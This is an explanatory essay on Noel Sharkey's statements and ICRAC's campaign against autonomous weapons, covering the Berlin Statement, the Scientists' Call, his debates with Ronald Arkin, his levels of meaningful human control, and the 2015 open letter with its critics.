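# Noel Sharkey's open letters and public statements on autonomous weapons

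## Who is Noel Sharkey, and what did his first statements on robot weapons ask for?

Noel Sharkey, born in Belfast in 1948, is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of academics and other experts that campaigns for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves. He has a doctorate in experimental psychology, worked at Yale, Stanford, Essex and Exeter before Sheffield, and became known among academics for his research on neural networks. According to ICRAC, he was editor-in-chief of the journal *Connection Science* for 22 years. The British public knows him better as chief judge of the television contest *Robot Wars*. When journalists began to ask him about military robots, he read every US military plan for uncrewed systems he could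 find and was alarmed. His article "Robot wars are a reality" appeared in the Guardian on 18 August 2007. He founded ICRAC in Sheffield with three other academics in September 2009.

He no longer chairs it. ICRAC now lists the philosopher Peter Asaro as chair and Sharkey as emeritus chair. The handover came after August 2019, when Asaro still spoke at the UN as ICRAC's vice-chair. (ICRAC has no connection with the similarly abbreviated ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross.)

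### The early case

Times Higher Education's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that Sharkey was openly courting press attention because armed forces had begun to use uncrewed vehicles to kill as well as to watch. His fullest early argument in his own words is *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), an article for the newsletter of Scientists for Global Responsibility. It begins with the question of who decides to fire. In 2002 a US Predator drone steered itself to a position above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to launch the missiles. That makes the Predator a tele-operated weapon, meaning an uncrewed weapon whose targeting decisions are made by a person at a distance. Military writers also describe this arrangement as having a "man in the loop". Sharkey thought that such a weapon brought the same ethical responsibilities as a traditional air strike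 and no others.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Sharkey saw these weapons becoming a higher priority for the US military, and he understood why. They are cheap to make and need so few people that one soldier could start a large attack by air and land.

His objections rest mostly on two rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objects, never civilians. Proportionality forbids attacks when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey (2009) counted robots' failure to meet these two rules among the most serious ethical concerns they raise.

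Sharkey's objection about distinction was technical. He argued that no robot could reliably tell a fighter from a bystander, or even a weapon from a harmless object, and he imagined a child in a war zone being killed because she offered a robot some of her ice cream. He also argued that a computer has no quantity to measure when judging proportionality, which commanders weigh from experience. He added that nobody could easily say who should answer for a wrongful killing. In 2008 he described these machines as "not bright enough to be called stupid" and wrote that armies were about to hand them decisions over life and death.

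As a remedy, the US Army was considering software that would act as an "artificial conscience". Sharkey doubted that programmers could foresee all the situations that might arise among civilians, since he thought there could be a nearly infinite number of them. He also feared that the mere promise of such software would quiet opposition to deploying the weapons too early. He bet a pint of beer with Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist who was working on such a system, over whether machines would be able to discriminate well enough within 25 years. Arkin expected that they would, and Sharkey thought that was too optimistic.

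An argument based on what machines cannot do weakens as they improve, and Sharkey allowed for this in his first demands. Scientific American reported that he proposed a global ban on autonomous weapons *until* they could comply with the rules of war. In the 2008 article he asked for international discussion and legislation on how, where and when armies might use autonomous robots, not for a ban.

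### The 2009 mission statement

ICRAC grew out of a meeting of authors who had read each other's papers. Sharkey and Asaro founded it with Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund, and Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Melbourne. *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013) describes how the four met in Sheffield, one of them electronically, and found that they shared a worry about military plans for armed uncrewed systems, which governments had not yet discussed among themselves. New Scientist reported ICRAC's founding on 30 September 2009, as ICRAC later noted.

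In the founding text, which ICRAC's *Mission Statement* reproduces, the four called on the international community to "urgently commence a discussion about an arms control regime" for military robots. They proposed five matters for that discussion:

- the potential of these systems to lower the threshold of armed conflict;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, because "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people";
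- limits on the range and weapons of remotely controlled systems, and on stationing them in ways that threaten other states;
- a ban on arming uncrewed systems with nuclear weapons;
- a prohibition on developing, deploying and using robotic space weapons.

A state could have met this request in full by sending a delegate to a meeting, where a ban on autonomous weapons would be one of five proposed agenda items. The other items draw more on arms control than on Sharkey's complaint about sensors. They cover how wars start as well as how they are fought, including the concerns that leaders may send uncrewed aircraft on missions for which they would not risk a pilot, and that two fleets of armed vehicles watching each other at close range may start shooting on a false signal.

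Sharkey had a further reason to keep remotely controlled weapons on the list. He told the journalist Andrew Gibson that outsiders would soon be unable to tell them from autonomous weapons. In Gibson (2010), *Humans versus robots*, he predicted that nobody would make clear whether a person was piloting a vehicle, only working its weapons, or doing neither. His examples were the American Crusher vehicle, the British Taranis aircraft and the SGR-A1 sentry guns that South Korea had deployed. If he was right, a treaty covering only autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, because the difference may lie in software that inspectors do not see.

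### The Berlin Statement

A year later, from 20 to 22 September 2010, ICRAC held its first large meeting, a workshop in Berlin on arms control for robots. The organisers planned to invite scholars, people from military research and planning, the Red Cross, politicians and a few non-governmental organisations, according to *Arms Control for Robots*, the project page of Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung, a German peace-research foundation that helped to fund the workshop. ICRAC dates the resulting Berlin Statement to October, but the blog Moral Machines quoted from it on 25 September in *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010).

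The signatories declared five beliefs. They held that the long-term risks of armed tele-operated and autonomous systems outweigh any short-term benefits. They called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force in conflict, and wanted at least one human being to be personally responsible and legally accountable for each such decision. They thought that these systems speed up warfare until people can no longer make responsible decisions, and that one-sided technical superiority encourages states to adopt forms of war that leave their own citizens less safe. They also held that an uncrewed vehicle has no more right than a crewed one to cross a border without permission. This last point was relevant in 2010, when the United States was using drones for targeted killings in countries with which it was not at war.

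The second belief covered more than the 2009 sentence about killing. In a note, the signatories also applied it to force that injures or incapacitates, to starting combat between military units, and to starting a war.

From these beliefs they drew two lists. They wanted an arms control regime to prohibit:

- the further development, acquisition, deployment and use of autonomous weapons;
- the arming of new kinds of autonomous or tele-operated systems with nuclear weapons;
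- robotic space weapons.

For tele-operated weapons, they asked only for restrictions on range, payload and endurance, on the number of each class a state may field, and on armed systems below a minimum size.

Mark Gubrud, then a researcher at the University of Maryland, presented the first version of the text. He later explained the change of tone since 2009 in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict* (2012), an essay on ICRAC's website that he offered as a personal view. The founders had proposed in 2009 that others "consider" a principle, whereas the signatories in Berlin asserted it as new, without claiming to derive it from existing law.

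Gubrud thought a ban needed a new principle because distinction and proportionality would not support one by themselves. Soldiers also misjudge figures in smoke or shadow, so perfection cannot be a legal requirement for machines. A commander who knows a weapon's limits might lawfully accept the risk of a mistake, as he does when sending in troops. A robot that recognises one wanted man could also spare lives compared with dropping a 500-pound bomb on a house. Gubrud concluded that if civilian casualties were the central concern, they would justify regulation and slow deployment.

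That is a serious objection to Sharkey's early case, and it came from a fellow signatory. It does not affect the Berlin principle, which applies however accurate the machines become. But the principle is unproven, and Gubrud conceded that it rested on a belief, though one he thought almost everyone shares.

The signatories also accepted that negotiators might exempt weapons and security systems in which automation "has long been customary", or cases with a compelling need for automation to protect human life from immediate threats. Gubrud had in mind guns such as the Phalanx, which ships use against incoming missiles and which must fire faster than a person can judge. He thought any credible treaty would have to permit them, provided that people supervise them continuously, keep them switched off until a warning comes, and use them only to defend a place or vehicle with people in it. The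 signatories refused to extend this exception to robots that defend themselves, and rejected in advance the claim that military necessity would require machines to decide on violence in order to survive or beat their opponents.

A majority of the participants in Berlin adopted the text by vote. ICRAC recorded above it that the others had differed over its details and over "the underlying questions of ethics, policy, and political strategy". Some participants could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for. ICRAC lists 21 endorsers, including Sharkey and the other three founders. Not all of them were confident in a ban. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, who both signed, contributed a paper to the journal issue that the four founders edited in 2013. As Altmann and colleagues summarise it, the two still wanted machines never to initiate lethal force, but they thought it would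 be very difficult to define autonomy and to verify what a robot can do. They suggested that the US president begin with an executive order on the country's own weapons.

In his statement after the workshop, Sharkey acknowledged that there had been no consensus on all of the issues, only agreement that states must act to prevent the indiscriminate use of armed robots. The technology site The Register printed his words to ridicule them. Its article *Fruitcake profs demand strict curbs on killer robots* (2010) made fun of the academics' other research interests and remarked that "everyone", in Sharkey's account, meant a rather exclusive group. Its one serious argument was that if the drone strikes stopped, crewed bombers would probably replace them and kill more people. The Berlin signatories had weighed long-term risks against short-term benefits without comparing drones with the aircraft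 that would replace them.

### From a discussion to a treaty

ICRAC was a small group of academics, and its demands gained influence when larger organisations took them up. Human Rights Watch approached it in February 2012 to ask how autonomous weapons stood under international humanitarian law. That October, the two met in New York with four other organisations, including the British group Article 36, and agreed to form a coalition for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In November, Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, and three days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive on autonomy in weapons. According to the founders, serious discussion among governments began then.

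The coalition took the name Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (now Stop Killer Robots), with ICRAC as a founding member. Wareham's (2013) *Report of the NGO Conference on the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* records that about 65 campaigners from 30 organisations met in London on 22 April 2013. The campaign formally launched at the UK Parliament the next day. Stephen Goose of Human Rights Watch said the aim was to pre-emptively prohibit a "form of warfare that should never come into existence", as quoted in the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Killer Robots in the Cross-hairs of New NGO Campaign*. That October, ICRAC released its Scientists' Call for a ban, signed by 272 experts.

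Governments took up autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. France proposed the first CCW meeting on the subject, according to *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* (Ethics & International Affairs, 2016). The CCW's member states decide by consensus, so a single objecting state can block a new agreement. Much of the debate has concerned "meaningful human control", which means control by a person who understands the target and the situation, and who has the time and means to decide on an attack or stop it.

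After that first meeting, in May 2014, ICRAC (2014) declared its 2009 mission fulfilled, and in July it adopted a new one. *ICRAC's new mission statement* (2014) demands "a legally binding treaty to prohibit the development, testing, production and use" of autonomous weapons "in all circumstances". It omits the Berlin exceptions and Sharkey's old condition that the ban last until the machines can obey the law. But it does not define an autonomous weapon, so a ship's missile-defence gun might still escape the ban if negotiators defined the term narrowly enough.

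On everything else, ICRAC now asked for less than the Berlin signatories had. The signatories had wanted a regime that limited the range, number and endurance of remotely controlled weapons. In 2014 ICRAC asked states to begin discussing "limitations, regulation and transparency" for such weapons. It also listed robotic space weapons and new uncrewed carriers of nuclear weapons for discussion. It no longer listed separately the concern that robots make wars easier to start, which had been the first of the five points in 2009. ICRAC probably narrowed its demands because the coalition it had joined was campaigning against autonomous weapons alone.

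## What did the 2013 Scientists' Call argue, and what did Sharkey tell the UN about human control?

ICRAC had already narrowed its demands to autonomous weapons by October 2013, when it released the Scientists' Call. The signatories wanted a ban on developing and deploying weapons "in which the decision to apply violent force is made autonomously". They left out the Berlin Statement's limits on piloted drones and its bans on robotic space weapons and nuclear-armed robots. ICRAC's *The Scientists' Call* (2012) is dated 11 November 2012, almost a year before its release, and by March 2013 Sharkey was asking engineers to sign it.

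ICRAC's press release of 16 October, *Computing experts from 37 countries call for ban on killer robots* (2013), names some of the 272 signatories. They include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto; Bruno Siciliano, a past president of the main professional society for roboticists; and James Hendler, a former chief scientist at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Sharkey said in the release that governments "need to listen to the experts' warnings" and that international talks were urgent.

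The experts made different arguments. Alan Bundy, a professor of automated reasoning at Edinburgh, predicted that autonomous weapons would violate the Geneva Convention because they could not tell combatants from civilians, which goes further than the text he signed. Hendler asked for laws on the "development and proper use" of the machines, and a state could pass such laws without banning anything. Hinton wanted researchers to promote the beneficial uses of AI by supporting a ban.

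Sharkey had made his own appeal in the magazine The Engineer. In *Say no to killer robots*, he told engineers that "you are the ones who know just how limited machines can be". In *A call for engineers to stop autonomous killing machines now*, Sharkey (2013) explained that many of them might not realise their work could end up in an autonomous weapon. He acknowledged that autonomy attracts the military because a remote pilot's command takes 1.5 to 4 seconds to move the aircraft, which is too slow for air combat, and a capable enemy can jam the link. But he thought the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy promised something impossible. It called for testing to minimise failures, including those in unanticipated situations, and he asked how researchers could possibly do that.

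### The arguments of the Call

The signatories feared that robots would weaken human responsibility for the use of force and obscure who should answer for the results. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) had listed who might be held responsible for a wrongful killing: the commander who sent the robot, the programmer, the manufacturer, the officials who chose to deploy it, or somebody who had tampered with it. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman replied that trials after the event are only one way to enforce the law of war. They argued that insisting on an individual to blame could block machines that would spare civilians. Sharkey answered that more civilians could die without a clear chain of accountability to enforce compliance.

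The signatories questioned whether autonomous weapons could meet the legal requirements, saying they knew of no clear scientific evidence that robots could identify targets accurately, understand a situation or judge proportionate force, either now or in the foreseeable future. This wording places the burden on those who want the weapons to prove that they can be lawful.

In a 2012 article, Sharkey argued in more technical detail that robots lacked adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program, and the common sense to interpret what they detect. The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and dives onto enemy radars, can check a signal against a database, but it cannot tell whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. On proportionality, he distinguished the easy problem of choosing the munition that does least damage from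 the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. The US military already had software for the easy problem, and it might reduce the deaths from an attack near a school of 200 children to 50.

The signatories also warned that encounters between weapons run by complex algorithms could be unstable and could start or escalate a conflict. Each side keeps its algorithms secret, so nobody can test opposing algorithms together beforehand.

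Better technology could resolve the doubts about identifying targets and understanding a scene. It is less clear that it could resolve the doubt about proportionality. A machine might learn to predict civilian deaths well, and even to match the judgments of experienced commanders, but there may be no correct way to weigh lives against military advantage for it to learn. Greater accuracy would not settle who is responsible for what a weapon does, though legislators could settle much of that by making the commander who deploys it liable. The danger from rival algorithms may grow as machines improve, because the enemy's machines improve too and everything happens faster.

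The Call ends with a principle that does not depend on any forecast: "Decisions about the application of violent force must not be delegated to machines." Speaking at the UN for ICRAC (2018) that August, Sharkey defended this principle on the grounds that a machine cannot recognise a human being as a human being or respect that person's dignity, and that having somebody to hold accountable does not make up for this. The principle is open to dispute. *Robots and Respect*, a philosophical review of the debate, finds that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a prohibition.

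### Arkin's case and Sharkey's reply

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Ronald Arkin (2014), the roboticist who made the beer bet with Sharkey, argued that human soldiers take revenge, panic, dehumanise the enemy and misunderstand orders, despite more than a century of humanitarian law. He wanted autonomous weapons to reduce civilian casualties, and thought they might do so without the full moral faculties of a human being. He summarised his argument for a Red Cross meeting in Geneva in March 2014, where Sharkey also spoke. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2014) prints both men's summaries.

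Arkin gave several reasons why a robot might do better. It need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It may carry sensors that see through walls. It may also combine information faster than a person can, and feel neither fear nor anger. It could also watch the soldiers beside it and report their crimes. He added that people under stress fit new information to what they already believe, and he connected this failing with the American warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argued that if robots could obey the law better than soldiers, using them might become a moral duty, and noted that Human Rights Watch had made a similar argument for precision-guided bombs in cities.

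The US Army had funded part of this work. Arkin called the results "baby-steps", as he had tested his prototype only in simulation. He expected success "not soon and not easily", and first in narrow situations. In a later exchange, he gave the examples of clearing rooms, countering snipers and guarding the perimeter of a demilitarised zone. But he saw no fundamental scientific barrier, and he doubted that anyone could enforce a ban, recalling that Pope Innocent II had banned the crossbow in 1139.

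Arkin and Sharkey debated at the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, on 13 May 2014. Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2014) records that Arkin called being human "the weakest point in the kill chain". Sharkey answered that decades of research had produced no reliable way for a machine to meet the duty of distinction, and he dismissed the prospect Arkin described as a "dream". He also objected to Arkin's picture of a single nation using the weapons in limited circumstances. He expected heavy investment, mass proliferation and enemies who would learn to trick the machines. After a silence, Jody Williams, a Nobel peace laureate who supported the ban, asked Arkin when the arms industry had ever made a weapon specifically to reduce civilian casualties. Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so this account comes from one side. But she also records a question that favours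 Arkin, from the US delegation the next day, which asked how the ethics change if autonomy can reduce civilian casualties.

Sharkey had attacked Arkin's language as well as his forecast. In his 2012 article he objected that Arkin's proposed software had no sensors and could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. It would need that information from other people's systems, which did not yet exist. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013) extends the criticism to a component that Arkin called guilt, a number that rises each time a person reports an ethical violation. When the number passes a set threshold, the robot stops firing. The article suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. The criticism of the label is fair, but it leaves open whether such a disabler would save lives.

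A better objection is that Arkin compared robots with the wrong alternative. A tele-operated robot doesn't need to protect itself either, and its pilot is out of danger. Some participants at the Red Cross meeting argued that remotely operated weapons under direct human control could provide many of the advantages claimed for autonomous ones. They would not provide all of them, because a pilot can still become angry and communication links can fail.

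Sharkey and Arkin were closer on deployment than a staged debate suggests. BBC's *'Killer robots' to be debated at UN* reports that Arkin supported a moratorium until robots could significantly reduce civilian casualties. Sharkey's early proposal had been a ban that would last only until the machines could obey the law. By 2014 they disagreed about whether research should continue in the meantime. Arkin wanted it to continue because he thought only research could show whether civilians would benefit. Sharkey thought that if the weapons failed, states that had spent heavily on them would not give them up.

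### What AI progress has changed

Sharkey predicted in 2012 that machines might gain "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" in narrow circumstances within fifty years. He suspected that human-level discrimination might be beyond computation, but allowed that an unforeseen breakthrough could change his mind. Progress came much sooner than that. According to Digital Watch's *Meaningful human control of weapons systems* (2018), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security told a UN side event in April 2018 that experts in 2014 had not expected machines to be good at recognising objects, but that machines could do it four years later.

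Sharkey's argument from definitions has held up least well. He held that a computer could not apply the category "civilian" until somebody specified every element of it. Neural networks don't need that specification because they learn categories from examples. By 2026, AI models can also describe a scene in words, infer what the people in it are probably doing and reason at length about unfamiliar problems. In his summary for the Red Cross, Sharkey had listed deliberative reasoning, inductive reasoning and perceiving patterns as things people do better than computers, but that distinction is no longer clear-cut.

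None of this measures how often a weapon would strike the wrong person in a village under fire where the enemy is using decoys. Sharkey's claims about unanticipated situations and adaptive enemies have therefore held up better than those about vision and common sense. He adjusted his case early, warning the UN that November, on behalf of ICRAC (2017), that "the underlying technology that will enable self-targeting is here". Nine months later he still saw no evidence that the technology would comply with the law, and he called relying on future improvements "hopeware".

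### From defining autonomy to specifying control

Delegates at the 2014 CCW meeting struggled to define "autonomous". France thought it premature to define the term, Canada found the concept subjective, and the United States saw "no clean dividing lines" between degrees of autonomy. Sharkey proposed there, as he had at the Red Cross in March, that weapons be classified by what the person does instead of by how independent the machine is.

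By 2017 Sharkey was pressing states to adopt a simple definition of autonomous weapons without delay. He suggested including any weapon that, after launch, can choose targets and use force on them "without meaningful human control", and asked governments to spend their time on which kinds of control they would accept. The difficulty with this definition is deciding what counts as meaningful control. It also widens the ban, because a weapon with a person at the controls would count as autonomous if that person's control was not meaningful. Sharkey intended this, and complained that states made "token efforts" to say there was a human somewhere in the loop.

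Sharkey returned to this point when he spoke for ICRAC (2018) on 10 April. He told delegates that it did not matter which computing methods made a weapon autonomous, and warned them against chasing definitions "down the rabbit hole of AI". A rule about the human role would also still apply if the technology changed, unlike his earlier arguments about sensors.

His working paper for the meeting supplies the content of such a rule. Sharkey, in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, starts from a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made familiar. Automatic reasoning is fast and handles routine tasks such as riding a bicycle. Deliberative reasoning is slow and suits decisions such as those of a diplomat, but it needs attention and memory, and stress or time pressure easily disrupts it. Automatic reasoning comes first, and people have to override it. Sharkey describes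 four of its habits that are dangerous in someone choosing targets:

- it neglects ambiguity and suppresses doubt;
- it invents causes and intentions to connect fragments of information;
- it tends to believe what it is told and to look for confirmation, so operators accept a computer's suggestions, a tendency known as automation bias;
- it attends to the evidence present and ignores what is absent.

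His example of the last habit is a man firing a rifle who looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats.

Arkin had used much the same psychology to argue for replacing people, but Sharkey used it to argue for giving them time and a clear view of the target. He ranked five arrangements by how well they allow for that, and his verdicts became stricter between 2014 and 2018.

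| Level | Division of work | Verdict in March 2014 | Verdict in April 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | Ideal |
| 2 | A program lists targets and a person chooses among them | Acceptable in suitable working conditions | Possibly acceptable, if the person deliberates |
| 3 | A program selects a target and a person must approve it | Possibly acceptable, with enough time | Unacceptable |
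| 4 | A program selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| 5 | A program selects a target and attacks with no person involved | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Level 3, where a person approves a target the computer has chosen, is the contested case because it looks like human control. Sharkey mentions people loading muckrakes, the long-handled tools that farmers use for dung, onto a truck. An observer may quickly assume they are loading rifles. Suppose that a program watching through a drone's camera makes the same mistake, marks the truck as a target and asks an operator to approve the attack. The image is ambiguous, but the operator sees the truck already marked as a target. People, long objects and a truck fit a story about fighters preparing for battle, and the computer's suggestion seems to confirm it. Nothing prompts him to ask about what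 he cannot see, such as a dung heap behind the barn or the absence of ammunition. He formally makes the decision by approving the attack, but nobody has checked whether the program interpreted the image correctly.

At Level 4, where the operator can only veto an attack, the farmers die if he hesitates. At Level 1, he deliberates before any attack and has to establish for himself who these people are. He could still get it wrong, since the mistake in Sharkey's example is a human error that doesn't require a computer. Arkin would point out that a program that reliably distinguished rakes from rifles would protect the farmers better than a hurried soldier. But operators who have watched a program succeed a thousand times have little reason to examine its next suggestion, so greater accuracy may leave them less able to catch the remaining errors.

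To support his verdict on Level 3, Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer M. L. Cummings, in which operators supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, the operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate. This is good evidence of automation bias in a military task, though the operators were allocating missiles, not identifying people. It does not show that the bias would persist if operators had more time. Cummings published it in 2006, eight years before Sharkey said the same arrangement could be acceptable with adequate time, so new experimental evidence does not explain his change of mind. Against the veto, he cites the American Patriot missile batteries that shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 during the Iraq war, killing three airmen.

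Speaking for ICRAC (2018) on 11 April, Sharkey used the psychology to set requirements for "each and every attack". The commander or operator must know the target area fully and be able to notice changes since the planning. They must take an active part, have time to consider whether the attack is necessary and whom else it may harm, and be able to stop it quickly. To secure this, Sharkey wanted rules for control by use, which governs what the operator must do, and control by design, which requires that a weapon be *incapable* of working without meaningful human control, so that an army could not remove the person when a war went badly.

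These conditions would rule out leaving a munition such as the Harpy to search an area for targets for hours, because civilians may enter the area after the commander sets it. Read strictly, they would also rule out missile-defence guns such as the Phalanx, which work at roughly Level 4. Sharkey told the Red Cross in 2014 that such systems may be acceptable against military objects, but his 2018 paper makes no exception for them.

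Two other ICRAC members, the lawyer Daniele Amoroso and the philosopher of science Guglielmo Tamburrini, later tried to repair this in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* They keep Levels 1 and 2 as the general rule but let states agree on exceptions. Approval could be enough for targets that people had already chosen and located at the planning stage, and a veto could be enough for defending sites or vehicles with people in them. They rule out Level 5 entirely. Their 2020 review of the debate, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, explains that they gave up on a single standard because one strict enough for a drone over a town would forbid a ship's missile defences, while one loose enough for the ship would leave the town unprotected.

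## What did the open letters of 2015 and 2018 add, and what did critics answer?

The 2015 letter brought the demand for a ban to far more people than ICRAC had reached, and gave different reasons for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, announced it in Buenos Aires on 28 July 2015, at the opening of the main international conference on AI. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, hosted the letter and helped organise it, according to co-founder Max Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015). Russell was one of the letter's main authors. Article 36's *AI experts call for autonomous weapons to be banned* records that Heather Roff of the University of Denver helped draft it.

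Sharkey did not organise the letter. ICRAC, the committee he chaired, welcomed it, and ICRAC's *LAWS an open letter from AI robotics experts* (2015) reports that "numerous members" signed it and commented on it in the media. The only comment credited to Sharkey there is in a CNET item of 27 July. He does not appear in the short lists of prominent signatories, such as the one in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*. His documented support therefore consists of speaking to the press and his committee's endorsement.

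The letter had some 1,500 signatures at its release. A day later Tegmark counted more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others. By 15 January 2016, 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), so researchers made up about 15 per cent of the total. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) showed 34,378 signatures in May 2026. Much of the press coverage focused on Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and other famous signatories. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Media Coverage on Killer Robots* (2015) lists 1,821 articles by 25 August 2015.

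### The arms-race argument

The 2015 open letter described autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". Its example was an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who meet certain criteria. It excluded cruise missiles and piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for those. The signatories thought armies could deploy autonomous weapons "within years, not decades".

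The 2015 letter predicted that if one major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would follow. Because the weapons need no rare materials, unlike nuclear ones, all the significant powers would mass-produce them cheaply. They would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and in time reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords bent on ethnic cleansing. To prevent this arms race, the letter called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Its signatories also feared that colleagues who built such weapons would turn the public against AI as a whole.

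The 2015 letter leaves out distinction, proportionality and responsibility, which took up much of the Scientists' Call. Peter Asaro returned to all three a week later in an essay for Scientific American, *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2015). But leaving them out had an advantage. The letter's argument from proliferation, unlike Sharkey's early case, gets stronger as machines improve, because a more accurate weapon is also more useful to an assassin.

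In *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*, two French computer scientists and an American philosopher criticized the 2015 letter paragraph by paragraph (Ganascia, Tessier and Powers, 2018). They shared the signatories' unease but thought the science did not support the letter. They also found two parts of its arms-race argument hard to reconcile. If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, warlords will not be able to buy them, just as only a few states have nuclear weapons. They partly answered this objection themselves by allowing that major powers might develop the weapons first and others might then copy them. Both parts of the argument can be true, because software is expensive to develop but cheap to copy.

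Mark Gubrud, who had presented the first draft of the Berlin Statement, signed the 2015 letter but doubted part of it. He told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the primary danger came from the superpowers, and he dismissed the idea of a small actor taking over the world with a superweapon as a "James Bond" fantasy.

Ganascia and colleagues also challenged the claim that autonomous weapons are "ideal" for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group. They saw no evidence that such weapons would be more precise than piloted drones, and they doubted that people who wage dirty wars care about precision. That is a fair criticism of the wording. But a dictator may still value the weapons because they do not need soldiers willing to shoot. The letter does not include this argument.

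The critics were less convincing on feasibility. They argued that if people cannot tell child soldiers from children playing war in a photograph, no machine can learn to do so from the same photograph, which is still true. But the letter's authors had written that deployment was feasible "practically if not legally". A quadcopter that attacks anything that moves is easy to build, as Ganascia and colleagues recognised when they noted that this criterion requires no AI. It would also be illegal, but the letter's authors feared buyers who would not mind breaking the law.

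### Could a ban work?

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the magazine IEEE Spectrum, published the best-known reply within days of the release. In passages quoted in Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn't Ban Killer Robots*, he argued that nobody could stop the technology. Companies want quadcopters with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads because customers want delivery drones, and armies want the same improvements. He also thought it made no sense to blame a technology for what people decide to do with it.

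Walsh had already conceded the first point in his launch article for The Conversation, where he wrote that a few lines of code could turn a self-driving car into a weapon and that a ban would not stop the technology from being developed. He expected a ban to work through stigma. Regular armies would be unlikely to use the weapons, and terrorists would have to build their own because no company would sell them any. His precedent was the UN protocol on blinding lasers, in force since 1998. Surgeons use the same technology to correct eyesight, but no arms manufacturer sells lasers for blinding soldiers.

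Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported ICRAC, called UN bans "virtually useless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (2015) and pointed to people who had lost legs to recently laid mines. Walsh answered him in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. He noted that 46 million anti-personnel mines had been destroyed since the treaty banning them, and that stigma limits the use of weapons even when some states refuse to give them up.

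Walsh's examples show that a ban can work without abolishing the technology behind a weapon, but they are weaker evidence about autonomous weapons. Armies have strong reasons to want autonomy, whereas they lost little by giving up blinding lasers. A ban that depends on a drone's software would also be harder to verify than a ban on mines, which inspectors can count in a depot. Walsh also wrote that the technology for swarms of armed quadcopters was practically on the shelves of hardware stores. If so, terrorists would lose little when arms companies refused to supply them. A treaty would probably restrain large, open purchases by states far better than it would restrain small groups.

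Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". Tegmark (2015) noted this in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, where he announced a response he had written with Russell and Walsh. Vice pointed out that futility alone is a poor reason to reject a ban. But a ban becomes dangerous if the states that obey it have to fight enemies who do not, and the letter contains no verification plan to reduce this risk.

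Ganascia and colleagues considered the request redundant because they believed that the Pentagon had imposed a ten-year moratorium in 2012. They were mistaken, since that year's directive set conditions for developing and approving autonomous weapons but did not forbid them. Walsh made a similar mistake when he listed the Pentagon among the supporters of a ban "for the time being".

### Could the weapons spare civilians?

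Ackerman's other argument was a simpler form of Arkin's. He proposed that a robot could check whether a person has a weapon, whether it is pointed at the robot, whether it has been fired and whether the robot has been hit. He also compared such robots with self-driving cars, in passages that George Dvorsky quoted in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. Ackerman argued that a car only 5 per cent safer than a human driver is still worth having, and that if armed robots could reduce casualties, we might be obliged to develop them.

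The 2015 letter barely discusses this. Its one sentence on casualties mentions those of the side that owns the machines, not civilian ones. The letter does state that AI could make battlefields safer without "new tools for killing people", and Walsh gave Communications of the ACM the example of software that helps identify targets while a person makes the final decision to fire. He thought this would help prevent mistakes like that of the Vincennes. Such software would provide some of the benefit Ackerman described without an autonomous weapon, though automation bias would limit it.

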